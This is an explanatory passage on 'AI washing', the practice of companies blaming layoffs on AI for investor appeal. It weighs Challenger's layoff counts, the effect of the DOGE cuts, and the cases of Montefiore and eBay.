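Critics accuse companies of AI washing when they credit AI with a decision, such as a job cut, that they made for other reasons. This can be tempting because "we are using AI to become more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* noted that some skeptics doubt that AI is the sole cause, and that some companies' shares have risen after a pivot to AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds surged about 600% after it announced one. Allbirds is an extreme case and its gain wasn't a reaction to layoffs, but it shows how much investors can reward a company for announcing a move to AI.

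Some of the growth in Challenger's count of AI layoffs may come from a change in wording. In 2025 the firm put 20,219 cuts in its "possibly AI" category. From January to July 2026 it put only 12 there, the Montefiore nurses. The number it attributed directly to AI rose 160%, from 54,694 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 142,393 in the same months of 2026. Counting both categories together would reduce the rise to about 90%, if the "possibly AI" category stayed nearly empty after July. This is a rough adjustment, because some of those 20,219 cuts had nothing to do with AI. But it fits Andy Challenger's observation that companies have moved from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

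AI's share of all layoffs has grown even faster, because federal cuts under the government's DOGE programme had largely stopped by 2026, which raised the share of every other reason. *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, put AI's share at 4.5% for 2025, when the DOGE cuts made up almost a quarter of all layoffs. Measured against the larger 2025 total, this year's AI count would be about 12% instead of 21%. The rise is still large after either adjustment, and AI washing may explain only part of it.

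Employers may also understate AI's role. Andy Challenger said that naming AI can win over investors but push away current and prospective employees, and he expected companies to become more careful as regulation takes shape. If Montefiore had accepted the union's description, the hospital's new contract would have required it to meet union leaders. An employer in that position has a reason to say as little about AI as possible, even if software did take over the work. New York's lack of AI notices could partly reflect similar caution.

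The charge of AI washing doesn't fit eBay, because the company never attributed its job cuts to AI. If anyone exaggerated AI's role, it was people outside the company. eBay may have understated that role, since it still needs to recruit engineers, and telling the remaining staff that software had made their colleagues unnecessary could hurt morale. Speaking broadly about priorities also helps the company avoid questions about which jobs might go next.

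But eBay also had a strong incentive to mention AI. In September, Iannone was telling investors that AI was a structural advantage for the company, and GameStop was arguing that eBay employed far too many people. A claim that AI had made eBay's teams much more productive would have supported Iannone's case and answered GameStop's criticism. eBay didn't make that claim, which is some evidence that it had no impressive savings to report, though it may have decided that the benefit wasn't worth the reaction from staff.
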